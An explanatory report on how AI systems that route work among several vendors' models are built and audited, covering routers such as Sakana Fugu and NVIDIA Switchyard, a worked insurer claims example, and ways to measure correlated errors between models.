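# AI systems that combine models from several vendors under one controller: how coordination fails and how it is audited

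## What a multi-vendor AI system is and what an audit of it must establish

A multi-vendor AI system uses models from different companies to answer a request and returns a single result. Most of the models are large language models, which produce text, computer code or other output in response to a written input called a prompt. For example, a user who requests a market report may receive one that one company's model drafted and another's corrected, with no indication in the report of which model did what.

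The controller is the program or model that decides which models work on a request and what goes back to the user. Engineers also call it a router, an orchestrator or a coordination layer. The pool is the set of models the controller may call, and a worker is a model from the pool that is carrying out a task for the controller. A vendor is a company that develops a model and sells access to it. A host is a company that runs a model and serves its answers, and it may also be the vendor. *Model routing with Google Cloud API Gateway* (Ahmad and Pujare, 2026) describes a Google service that sends requests to Google's own Gemini models, Anthropic's Claude or an open model from OpenAI, all running on Google's platform. Google operates the controller, hosts both Gemini and Claude, and is the vendor of Gemini, while Anthropic is the vendor of Claude.

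An audit uses evidence to check systematically whether a system works as its operator describes. Much of the work of auditing a single model is testing its answers. Testing answers is not enough for a multi-vendor system, because an error can begin inside a model, in the choice of that model, or when work passes from one model to the next, and the final answer may look the same in every case.

### Four ways of combining models

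In the simplest arrangement, the controller chooses one model for each request. OpenRouter, which calls itself the largest marketplace for AI models, gives developers access to many vendors' models through one interface and offers an "Auto Router" that can choose the model for them. According to 潘, in *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, the customer sets a preference between cost and quality on a scale from 0 to 10. In mid-2026 the router picked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, an inexpensive Google model, about a third of the time, and OpenAI's more powerful GPT-5.5 only about 10% of the time. A startup, Not Diamond, supplies the router's technology, so the customer may never have dealt with the company that makes the routing decision.

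Products of this kind are also called gateways. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, distinguishes a router, which sends each request to a chosen model, from a gateway, which sits between a company's applications and the model providers and does routing as one of its jobs. The routing rules can be simple. In Google's gateway, a developer writes them into a configuration file that matches model names to destinations and specifies a default.

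Perplexity Computer, which the AI search company Perplexity launched in February 2026, divides one task among several models. The user describes a result, and the system breaks the work into tasks and subtasks for sub-agents, which are model-driven programs that can search the web, process data or call other services. They work in parallel, so one can draft a document while another collects the data for it, as in an example from Techzine. The system had 19 models at launch. Goldman (2026), in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*, lists Claude Opus 4.6 for orchestration and coding, Gemini for deep research, xAI's Grok for quick, light tasks, and ChatGPT 5.2 for long-context recall and wide search. Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI* describes a later addition that offers newer cloud models and can give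 part of a task to a small model on the user's own computer, so that sensitive files stay there. An auditor therefore could not rely on the February list to describe the current system.

In a third arrangement, one vendor's model reviews another's draft. Microsoft's Researcher, an agent that writes research reports inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, does this in its Critique mode. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, a GPT model from OpenAI generates the report and Claude then reviews it. Claude checks the quality of the sources, looks for gaps, requires a citation for every key claim and produces an improved version. Critique is the default once a customer's administrator has allowed Anthropic's models, though the feature is still in an early-access programme.

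Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten domains. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) reports that Critique scored higher than the single-model Researcher by 3.33 points on breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 on presentation and 2.58 on factual accuracy, with statistically significant gains in eight of the ten domains. Microsoft was testing its own product, and the grader, GPT-5.2, came from the same vendor as the model that writes the drafts, though Microsoft chose it as the strictest of the three graders that DRACO's designers had tried.

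Researcher also has a mode called Model Council, in which a GPT model and Claude each write a complete report on the same question at the same time. A separate judge model then summarises where the two reports agree, where they diverge and what each contributed alone. Users keep both full reports and can check the summary against them, which not every product built this way allows. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, now has a tier in which eight reviewing agents examine the same code change and the system combines their findings into one review.

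### Why organisations use several vendors

Companies most often cite cost as their reason for combining models from several vendors. Vendors charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a word fragment, and the strongest models cost many times more per token than small ones. The software company Palantir says its router cut computing costs by 97% in one case by moving a task from GPT-5.1 to the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. Both models come from OpenAI, so this kind of saving does not require a second vendor. Companies add vendors to get the lower prices of open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that any host can run them. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* found in August 2026 that the five most popular models on OpenRouter were all open-weight or open source, and that no Anthropic model was in the top ten. Business Today's *Snowflake claims 3x token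 efficiency from AI model routing* notes that a cheaper model may save nothing overall if its output needs substantial reworking.

A second motive is that models have different strengths. VentureBeat reported at the launch of Computer that Perplexity had built it on the view that models are specialising rather than converging, and Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, compared the pool to a team whose members have different skills. The DRACO results that gauravanand reports give some evidence for combining models, since Researcher scored higher with a second model reviewing the draft, although a second pass by the same model might have brought part of that gain. But a second model can also do harm. In an experiment that LeadDev describes, letting OpenAI's Codex rewrite Claude's code cut the share of tasks passed from 91.4% to 82.8%. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the storage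 company Box, told Marshall that the choice among leading models now matters less than the harness, the code that feeds a model its instructions and controls its tools. Combining vendors probably helps on some tasks, but whether it helps on a particular company's tasks depends on which model gets which job, and general benchmarks will not show whether it does.

Companies also combine vendors to avoid depending on one supplier. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) interprets Critique and Council partly as Microsoft diversifying away from OpenAI. Some businesses want to keep their data away from the large AI laboratories and set their routers to avoid them. This independence is only partial, since changing models can still take considerable work. In a VentureBeat survey of October 2026, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced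 the model in a working application within the past year, and 70% of those said the change took a few weeks or more of extra engineering. A company that routes everything through one gateway also becomes dependent on the gateway's provider. OpenRouter (2026) promises that its routing decisions will keep serving the user now that the payments company Stripe is buying it. That may well be true, but a customer who sees only the answers cannot confirm it.

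Nobody seems to have counted multi-vendor systems directly, so their scale must be estimated from related figures. OpenRouter said in August 2026 that it processed more than 10 trillion tokens a day from over 400 models, for more than 10 million developers and companies. Stripe counts over 80 providers behind those models, according to FrenchWeb's *Après le SaaS, STRIPE veut aider les opérateurs IA à facturer*. Stripe did not disclose what it is paying for OpenRouter, but *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cites press reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion.

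The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers at large companies and found that 81% used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year before. The firm is an investor in OpenAI (The Decoder, *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*), and the 81% includes models still in testing (TechRadar, *OpenAI models are the top favorites for enterprise users right now*). A company can also use three model families in three separate applications, with no controller connecting them. Other companies have several controllers. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports that the median enterprise runs three orchestration platforms at once, partly because enterprises do not fully trust any single vendor.

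*Your enterprise AI footprint is about three times bigger* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the security company Snyk's findings from 3,044 corporate software environments. Four providers accounted for about 71% of the models Snyk could identify, so pools of models that look varied will often draw on the same few companies. Nearly half of the organisations declared no models in their code because their AI came through third-party services and packages, and some of them may be running a multi-vendor system without knowing it.

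### What each party can see

The customer sees the final answer. Each model's vendor, or its host if that is a different company, sees only the calls to that model. The full sequence of calls exists only at the controller, because every prompt and output passes through it.

Google's gateway shows how this separation arises. The customer's application identifies itself to the gateway, not to the model provider. The gateway converts the request into the format that the chosen model expects, adds its own credentials and sends it on. The host cannot tell from this rewritten request which other models the gateway considered or what will happen to the answer.

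Operators can choose to show customers which model handled each request. Snowflake, a data company, does this and also limits its router to models that the customer's administrators have approved. Some customers no longer care which model they get, though, a founder of the routing company Tetrate told Marshall. Even a controller with complete logs cannot verify which model produced an answer, because it records only what it requested and what came back, and relies on the host to identify the model.

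### An insurer's claims service

The example from here on is an invented system in which an insurer handles claims with three models, A, B and C, each from a different vendor. The controller classifies each claim as routine or disputed. A routine claim, such as a cracked windscreen with a repair bill attached, goes to one model, which decides whether to pay. A disputed claim goes to all three, and the controller takes the majority decision. In both cases a reviewing model checks the result before the insurer writes to the policyholder.

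Suppose a policyholder claims for water damage and the insurer's loss adjuster thinks the leak was old. The controller classes the claim as disputed and sends the file to all three models. A and B recommend refusal and C recommends payment. The controller records a refusal by two votes to one and passes it to the reviewing model, which approves it. The policyholder sees only the resulting letter. C's vendor has, at most, one prompt and one recommendation to pay, and does not learn that the other models outvoted C. Only the controller's records contain the split vote, so it is lost if the operator did not keep them.

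If the refusal was wrong, the insurer will want to know why, and whether other claims were wrongly refused too. An auditor of the service must answer six questions.

- Do the models fail together? A and B may have misread the same exclusion clause for the same reason, in which case the second vote added almost nothing to the first.
- Are the routing decisions good? Had the controller classed this claim as routine, one model would have decided it and there would have been no vote.
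- Do handoffs preserve the work? A handoff is the passing of work, with some or all of its context, from one model to another. The reviewing model can check only what it receives, and it may have received the verdict without the plumber's report or C's reasons for paying.
- Can failures be traced? Months later, someone has to be able to find out whether the fault lay with a model, with the vote, with the review or with the file that went in.
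- Is the record true? The log may name model B when the host in fact served something cheaper, and whoever runs the controller may be able to edit the log.
- Who is responsible? The candidates are the insurer that sent the letter, the company that operates the controller (if that is not the insurer), and the vendors and hosts of the models, each of which can point out that it handled only a part of the claim.

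## Mapping how the controller chooses models and divides work

An auditor of the insurer's claims service would start by listing the models in the pool, the rule the controller uses to choose among them, the inputs to that rule and, if a company trained the controller, the training objective. The later tests depend on this inventory, because an auditor can't measure whether models A and B make the same mistakes without knowing that the controller calls both, or judge a routing decision without knowing what the designers wanted the rule to achieve.

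The entry for the pool should give each model's exact version, its host and the dates on which it was in use. It should also cover any models the controller itself uses. Some controllers use a small language model, called a judge or a classifier, to help choose a worker, and that model can come from another vendor. *How many of your agent's calls actually need a frontier model?* (Tangedipalli and Singh, 2026) describes a test at the software company LangChain in which the controller divided work between an NVIDIA model and Claude, with a Google model as the judge. The judge accounted for 21.2% of the spending, although it did none of the customer's work.

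Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More with Less*, describe a router as a component that receives text data such as a user's query. Many controllers use more than text. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists prices, response times, server load, errors and the internal states of models as possible signals. If load is one of the inputs, the same request could go to model A in the morning and model B in the afternoon, so an auditor who replays the text of an old request may not reproduce the original choice.

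### Written rules, learned rules and rules that react

A written rule, such as the configuration file in Google's gateway, is the easiest kind to audit because the auditor can read it. NVIDIA's NeMo Switchyard, an open-source library that sends an application's requests to different models, offers more routing options. According to NVIDIA's *Overview* of the options, a route can always use one model, or it can split requests at random, for example by sending 30% to the stronger of two models. An auditor can check the overall proportion of a random split, but no individual choice has a reason behind it.

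NVIDIA's *LLM Classifier Routing* describes a rule in which a language model evaluates each request and picks a weak or a strong model, with a default for low-confidence cases. The operator can set the controller to keep the first confident choice for the rest of the conversation. Later messages then go to a model chosen based on an earlier message, so an auditor needs the whole conversation to find out why that model was used.

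Learned selection replaces the written criteria with a prediction. Switchyard's "prefill router" uses the internal state of a language model processing the request to estimate how likely each model in the pool is to succeed. A separate policy then weighs those estimates against cost and speed. The auditor has to examine both, because a policy that favours cheap models can still send hard claims to a weak model even when the estimates are good. Tangedipalli and Singh describe this router as a research project not yet ready for production.

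Other rules react to what happens during a task. Switchyard's stage router is meant for agents that use tools heavily, such as coding agents, whose work leaves a steady record of files read, edits made and tests passed or failed. NVIDIA's *Stage-Router Routing* describes how the router weighs these signals. Recent errors, long activity without any reading or writing, and exploration without output count towards a "capable" model, while recent edits count towards a cheaper "efficient" one. The router combines the signals into a confidence score between 0 and 1 and acts on it only above a threshold. NVIDIA recommends 0.5 as a starting point. One full signal gives about 0.46, so the router normally needs a second signal favoring the same model before it switches from its default. A critical error overrides the calculation and brings in the capable model. If the confidence is too low, the request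 goes to the default model, or to a classifier if the operator has added one.

Switchyard records which of these paths led to each decision. Each response also includes the chosen model's name and a short reason, for example that the router selected the weak model with a confidence of 0.612. An auditor can use this information to check whether the program applied its own rule.

The escalation router, which LangChain tested, starts every conversation on the cheaper, weaker model. NVIDIA's *Escalation-Router Routing* explains that from the third turn onwards, a judge model reads a summary of recent work. If the judge finds sustained trouble, the router moves the conversation to the stronger model for the rest of the task. If the judge takes too long or returns invalid output, the conversation stays on the weaker model. If a conversation passes to another server process and the operator has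 not set up shared storage, it silently restarts on the weaker model, even if the router had already escalated it.

An auditor cannot learn how often each model does the work from even a complete description of such a rule. Tangedipalli and Singh ran 145 tasks through the escalation router five times with the same settings. The share of calls that went to the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, ranged from 4.1% to 9.1%, and the cost of a run ranged from $2.16 to $3.61. They also required two adverse verdicts before a switch, whereas the default in NVIDIA's documentation is one. An auditor therefore needs the logs and settings of the running system as well as the manual, and should look for ways around the rule. In Switchyard, for instance, an operator can name a separate model for sub-agents, and any request that carries a sub-agent label then goes straight to that model.

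Business Standard distinguishes a router, which picks the model for a given call, from an orchestrator, which decides what happens next, who does it and when the task is finished. Switchyard is a router, so a system built on it may have a second program whose rules the auditor must also map. Sakana Fugu, a commercial product, has one version that only chooses models and another that also divides the work.

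### How Fugu scores each worker

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, launched Fugu in June 2026. Customers use it like a single model, but it passes their requests to models from other vendors. The company's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions: Fugu, which chooses one worker model for each input, and Fugu-Ultra, which plans several steps for several workers. The report names Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as members of a large and diverse pool, so this list may be incomplete.

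Fugu's controller is a language model with a small set of added trained weights called a "selection head". As the language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called hidden states. The selection head takes one of these lists and produces a score for each worker in the pool, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The controller never has to write any text, which keeps the delay short, and it can choose a different worker at each turn of a long task.

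The design comes from *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a research system built on a model with about 0.6 billion parameters. TRINITY's head used about 10,000 weights to turn the model's hidden state, a list of 1,024 numbers, into ten scores. Seven scores were for choosing a model and three for assigning it a role: planning, carrying out the work or checking it. Fugu drops the roles. An engineer could print every weight in a head of this size and repeat the arithmetic by hand, but the numbers in a hidden state have no labels, so the result would not give a claims handler a usable reason. Xu and colleagues found that a simple statistical classifier could tell perfectly from the hidden states which of four benchmarks a question came from. The head's choices therefore probably depend largely on the type of task, although that does not explain why two questions of the same type went to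 different models.

Sakana AI trained Fugu in two stages. In the first, every worker attempted each question several times, and the company compared the attempts with a known solution. For worker j, the average reward r(j) is then a measure of how well it did on that question. The training target is a probability for each worker:

p(j) = exp(r(j)/τ) / [exp(r(1)/τ) + exp(r(2)/τ) + … + exp(r(K)/τ)]

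Here K is the number of workers and τ, the "temperature", controls how strongly the target favours the best worker. Suppose models A, B and C each try a question four times, and A is right four times, B three times and C once, so their average rewards are 1, 0.75 and 0.25. At τ = 0.25, the three exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives targets of 70.5% for A, 25.9% for B and 3.5% for C. At τ = 1, the targets would be 44%, 35% and 21%.

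Training adjusts the head and a small part of the language model behind it to bring the controller's probabilities as close as possible to these targets across all the questions. The company calls the targets "soft" because they keep the size of the differences between workers, whereas a simple label would record only the best worker. If the controller chooses B in the example, it has not necessarily malfunctioned, because the training target gives B a probability of about a quarter. An auditor should also ask whether the running product always picks the worker with the highest score or draws at random according to the probabilities, since random draws can send identical requests to different workers.

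The second stage uses whole tasks, mostly because single questions do not show how a model behaves with tools. Sakana AI found that some models were good at planning but less reliable at editing files or responding to errors. It therefore built tasks from real sessions in coding programs such as Claude Code and Codex, and tuned the controller on them with an evolutionary method called sep-CMA-ES. The method makes many slightly altered copies of the controller's trainable weights and tests each copy on the tasks, scoring 1 for each task finished and 0 otherwise. It then averages the best copies, counting the better ones more heavily, and repeats the process from the result.

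The controller's behaviour depends on the training method as well as the reward. Xu and colleagues trained TRINITY's controller in several ways. With an evolutionary method, it learned to favour the strong models. With REINFORCE, a common reinforcement-learning method, it continued to choose almost evenly among all seven, and with random search it often settled on a single model or role. After evolutionary training, the controller used only three of the seven models for programming problems, all closed commercial ones, so an auditor who relied on the official pool would have tested four models that did none of that work.

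### How Fugu-Ultra plans a workflow

Fugu-Ultra's controller writes a plan of up to five steps in ordinary language. Each step contains a subtask, the number of the worker assigned to it, and an access list of the earlier results that worker will receive. Workers otherwise do not see each other's work within one workflow. The output of the last step becomes the answer.

The method comes from *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025), which gives a programming example. The user wants a function that counts certain sections of a list. The controller, called the Conductor, has model 2 develop an efficient algorithm, with an empty access list, and then has model 0 write it in Python, with access to all the earlier work. In the insurer's service, such an access list would show whether the reviewing model had received the plumber's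 report or only the verdict.

Sakana AI trained Fugu-Ultra by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's well-rewarded outputs more likely. A plan that the software cannot read earns 0, a readable plan that leads to a wrong answer earns 0.5, and one that leads to the right answer earns 1. The controller writes several plans for the same question, and training compares each plan's reward with the group's average. If four plans earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.625, so training makes plans like the first two more likely and plans like the others less likely. The two correct plans get the same credit, even if one used a single worker and the other used five. If all four plans are correct, their rewards all equal the average, so the comparison doesn't favor any of them.

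The wording of the subtasks matters as well as the choice of workers. Nielsen and colleagues trained Conductors with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters. Both came to choose the same mix of workers, but the larger one scored higher on programming problems, which the researchers attribute to better instructions. A log that listed only the chosen models would make the two controllers look identical, so the auditor also needs the text that each worker received. The Conductor framework also allows the controller to name itself as a worker and draw up a further plan, in which case the log has to show which plan each step belonged to.

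### What the training objectives leave out

These rewards measure whether the final answer was right or the task complete. They contain no term for whether anyone can explain the choice of worker or whether similar requests go to the same worker. As long as both models were likely to succeed, Fugu's training would give it no reason to avoid sending two nearly identical water-damage claims to different models, even though the policyholders might object.

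The rewards also depend on having a known correct answer. Every question in Fugu's first training stage had a known solution, and Fugu-Ultra's reward compares the final output with one. A disputed insurance claim often has no agreed answer until an ombudsman or a court decides it. A controller could therefore choose models very well for mathematics and programming but poorly for these claims.

Customers pay for correct results, and a controller may develop other good habits without being rewarded for them. The Conductor is some evidence for this. It used three steps on average, although nothing in its training penalised longer plans, and it planned more steps for programming than for easier multiple-choice questions. But an unrewarded habit could disappear in the next round of training without anyone noticing, since the scores might stay the same.

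An auditor with access to internal records could learn much more from Fugu-Ultra than from Fugu. Fugu-Ultra's plans are readable and show each worker's task and the information it received, while the equivalent record for Fugu is a list of scores. Nielsen and colleagues also found that the Conductor reasons in writing about a task's difficulty before it plans, although the reward does not depend on whether that reasoning accurately explains the choice.

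### Benchmark results and the distribution of work

Sakana AI compared both versions with three members of the pool in June 2026. The table gives the highest score among the three and the model that achieved it.

| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best pool member |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Bench Pro (software engineering) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
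| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (many subjects) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| GPQA Diamond (natural science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
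| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) |
| Long Context Reasoning (long documents) | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

Fugu-Ultra beat the best pool member on seven of the eleven benchmarks, tied on one and fell behind on three. Its clearest gains were in programming, and it gained nothing on long texts. Fugu also beat the best pool member on seven, but it scored about ten points lower than Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE Bench Pro and about eight lower than GPT-5.5 on MRCRv2. A customer with either kind of work would have done better to call the stronger model directly.

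The smaller differences may mean little, since most of the pool members' scores come from their vendors or public leaderboards rather than Sakana AI's own runs. On LiveCodeBench and SciCode, the company also fixed faults in the test software that made some correct programs fail, then compared its results with scores that others had measured. If they had not made the same fixes, part of Fugu's lead on these two benchmarks comes from the fixes.

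The TRINITY experiments were better controlled, though they used older models. Xu and colleagues gave the individual models five times the usual text allowance, to match TRINITY's five turns, and report that TRINITY still did better. It averaged 70.4 over four benchmarks, against 66.0 when they kept the roles but sent everything to GPT-5. On one of the four, a test of general reasoning, sending everything to Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43.0, while letting the controller choose scored 40.7. Choosing among models can help, but an operator should still compare its controller with always using the best single model.

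Sakana AI has also published how Fugu distributed the work in these tests. Both versions relied most on GPT-5.5 for Terminal Bench and on Gemini for GPQA Diamond. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fugu-Ultra divided the questions almost evenly among the three models, sending most mathematics questions to GPT-5.5 and most chemistry and biology questions to Gemini. Fugu calls only one model at a time, but it sometimes combined models within a task. On Terminal Bench, for example, it had GPT-5.5 build a solution and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 at critical points in the debugging. These patterns mostly match the models' known strengths, but they are averages over public tests, so a customer cannot use them to determine which model handled a particular request.

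They are also out of date. In August 2026, Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reported that newer models had joined the pool and that scores had risen by up to 7.9 points. Fugu-Ultra has since reached version 2.0, which Sakana AI says uses a swappable pool of open and specialised models and does not rely on individual proprietary frontier models. The June version drew on three proprietary frontier models. When a new frontier model comes out, the company expects to spend about two weeks training and evaluating updated versions of Fugu, so an auditor's map of the system could be wrong within a month.

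### What Sakana AI discloses and what customers can control

Customers cannot find out from the service which models worked on their requests. The product page, Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, says that routing information is "not exposed by design" because Fugu's model selection and coordination are proprietary. This secrecy is commercially understandable. Other companies make most of the models, so coordination is a large part of what Sakana AI sells, and a competitor that could see the choices could train a controller to imitate them. But the company has already published the general method, and Switchyard shows that naming the chosen model in each response is technically simple. Withholding this information for individual requests is a business decision that Sakana AI could change, either for all customers or only for an auditor.

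Only Sakana AI can change the pool of models in two of its products, although its launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, presented the pool as entirely swappable and as protection against dependence on any one vendor. Fugu-Ultra's pool is fixed because, the company says, the product's performance depends on all the models in it. The pool of Fugu Max, a newer version with the largest number of models, is fixed because the controller has to balance cost against performance. A bank that must keep its data away from a particular vendor cannot exclude that vendor from either product through the ordinary settings, although Sakana AI offers to discuss special configurations with large customers.

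Customers will soon be unable to infer from the price which models handled a request, either. Until January 5, 2027, Fugu is priced at the standard rate of one underlying model, which the product page describes in one passage as the most expensive model involved in the work and in another as the most expensive model in the customer's chosen pool. Only under the first reading could a customer learn anything about an individual request from its price. After that date, Fugu will cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, or $7 and $35 for long inputs, regardless of which models it uses or how many. Fugu-Ultra and Fugu Max already have fixed rates. Fixed prices make budgeting easier, but Sakana AI keeps the difference if a cheaper model does the work, and customers have no direct way to check how often that happens.

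Customers can choose among the versions, see each request's token count and cost, and refuse to let Sakana AI train on their data. In Fugu itself, they can also exclude particular models to meet privacy or compliance requirements. An insurer that excluded all but one model would know which one was supposed to decide its claims, but it would be paying for a controller that could no longer choose between models.

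## Measuring whether the models fail together

Once the auditor knows which models the claims service calls, the next step is to measure how often they are wrong about the same claims. The insurer pays for three opinions on a disputed claim because it expects that when one model misreads a policy, the other two will outvote it. But buying from three vendors does not make the models' errors independent, which would mean that a mistake by one model does not change the chance of a mistake by another. The errors are correlated if they coincide more often than independent errors would.

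### What shared errors do to the insurer's vote

Suppose models A, B and C each reach the wrong decision on 10% of disputed claims. If their errors are independent, the chance that A and B are wrong while C is right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%. The chance is the same for each of the other two pairs, for a total of 2.7%, and all three models are wrong on another 0.1%. The majority is therefore wrong on 2.8% of claims, so voting removes more than two-thirds of the errors a single model would make.

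Now suppose 5% of claims mislead all three models, perhaps because an exclusion clause has unusual wording. Each model still errs on 10% of claims overall, so it errs independently on about 5.3% of the rest. The majority is wrong on all of the misleading claims and about 0.8% of the others, or about 5.8% of all claims. Testing each model separately would show a 10% error rate in both cases.

| Per 10,000 disputed claims | Independent errors | 5% of claims mislead all three |
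|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by each model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions by the majority | 280 | 576 |
| Wrong decisions on which all three agree | 10 | 501 |
| Split votes, right or wrong | 2,700 | 1,421 |

The third row matters most for how the insurer uses the vote, because an insurer would naturally trust unanimous verdicts and send split votes to a person. That is sensible if errors are independent, since only about one unanimous verdict in 730 is wrong. With the shared errors, about one in 17 is wrong, and staff who reviewed only split votes could catch at most 75 of the 576 wrong decisions.

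The effective number of models expresses this loss as a single figure. It is the number of independent models that would reduce error as much as the correlated models actually do:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

N is the number of models and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If N estimates have the same variance and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is [1 + (N − 1)r]/N times the variance of one estimate. For independent estimates, the factor is one divided by their number. Setting the two factors equal and solving for the number of independent estimates gives the formula. In the insurer's second case r is about 0.47, so three models count as about 1.5 independent ones. As N grows, the result approaches 1/r, so even a hundred models with the same correlations would count as only about two.

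The formula assumes that errors are of equal size, that every pair of models has the same correlation, and that answers are combined by a plain average. It suits estimates of repair costs better than votes on whether to pay, for which it is only a rough guide. It also measures scatter and leaves out any bias the models share. If all three underestimate the cost of water damage by a fifth, their average will too.

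The effective number of independent models is often low when measured. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors correlated at about 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, and that number barely changed between five copies and forty. Across four different model families the correlation was 0.40, so ten forecasters were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models on rough numerical estimates, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Both experiments used small models, so the figures may not carry over to the models an insurer would buy.

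### Why models from different vendors make the same mistakes

Vendors train their models on much of the same public text, so a misconception that is common on the web can end up in all of their models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists other things two models can share, including their starting weights, their later training, and the tools and prompts around them. Changing vendors mostly removes the shared training procedure and may remove the shared weights, but it usually leaves the shared text. In the insurer's service, all three models also receive the same file from the same controller, so a missing page misleads all of them.

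Preference optimisation, a later stage of training that steers a model towards the answers raters preferred, may add to the problem. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 from before and after this stage. The correlation between errors in separate runs of the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter one. This shows that the stage makes a model repeat its own mistakes more consistently, but only suggests that it pushes different vendors' models towards the same mistakes.

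*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of different models. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer to the questions they both got wrong. The average was 60% on Helm, where random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face it was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

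Kim and colleagues then estimated how much of this agreement was associated with a shared developer. On Helm, having the same developer raised agreement by only 2.2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by 5.5. On Hugging Face, having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 points, and a shared base architecture added 7.6. A mixed pool is therefore somewhat better than a pool from one developer, but two models of average accuracy from different developers still chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on Helm and 40% on Hugging Face.

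Models from different companies can also be near-duplicates. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which were about 22% of the total. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related. An auditor would have found the match by comparing answers, but not by reading the list of vendors.

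### Three measures for a pair of models

In the insurer's second case, models A and B are each wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 claims. Both are wrong on 526 claims, whereas independent errors would coincide on 100.

For multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This is the easiest measure to explain, but it leaves out how often both models are wrong, so two accurate models that fail together on one question in a thousand can score 100%. It is also useless for a decision with two outcomes, because if A and B are both wrong about whether to pay, they must have given the same answer. The insurer could apply it to the reason for a refusal or the amount of a payment, where there are many ways to be wrong.

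To calculate the correlation of errors, the auditor records 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one on every claim, then correlates the two models' columns. For A and B it is (0.0526 − 0.01)/(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.47. The correlation does not depend on which wrong answer each model gave. Two models that both miscalculate a payment count as failing together even if one is too high and the other too low, although averaging the two amounts would have helped.

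The correlation can mislead in another way when the models make forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The correlations stayed as high when Spiro removed the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models behave almost like one model.

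The correlations do not establish that the models make a common mistake, because both errors in a pair are calculated from the same outcome. If two forecasters picked probabilities at random, independently and without seeing the question, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the questions resolved as yes, their errors would correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. That is higher than the correlation for any of Spiro's three pairs. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common mistake.

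Chance-corrected measures compare the observed agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone, so 85% agreement between them means little. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use this form:

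(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

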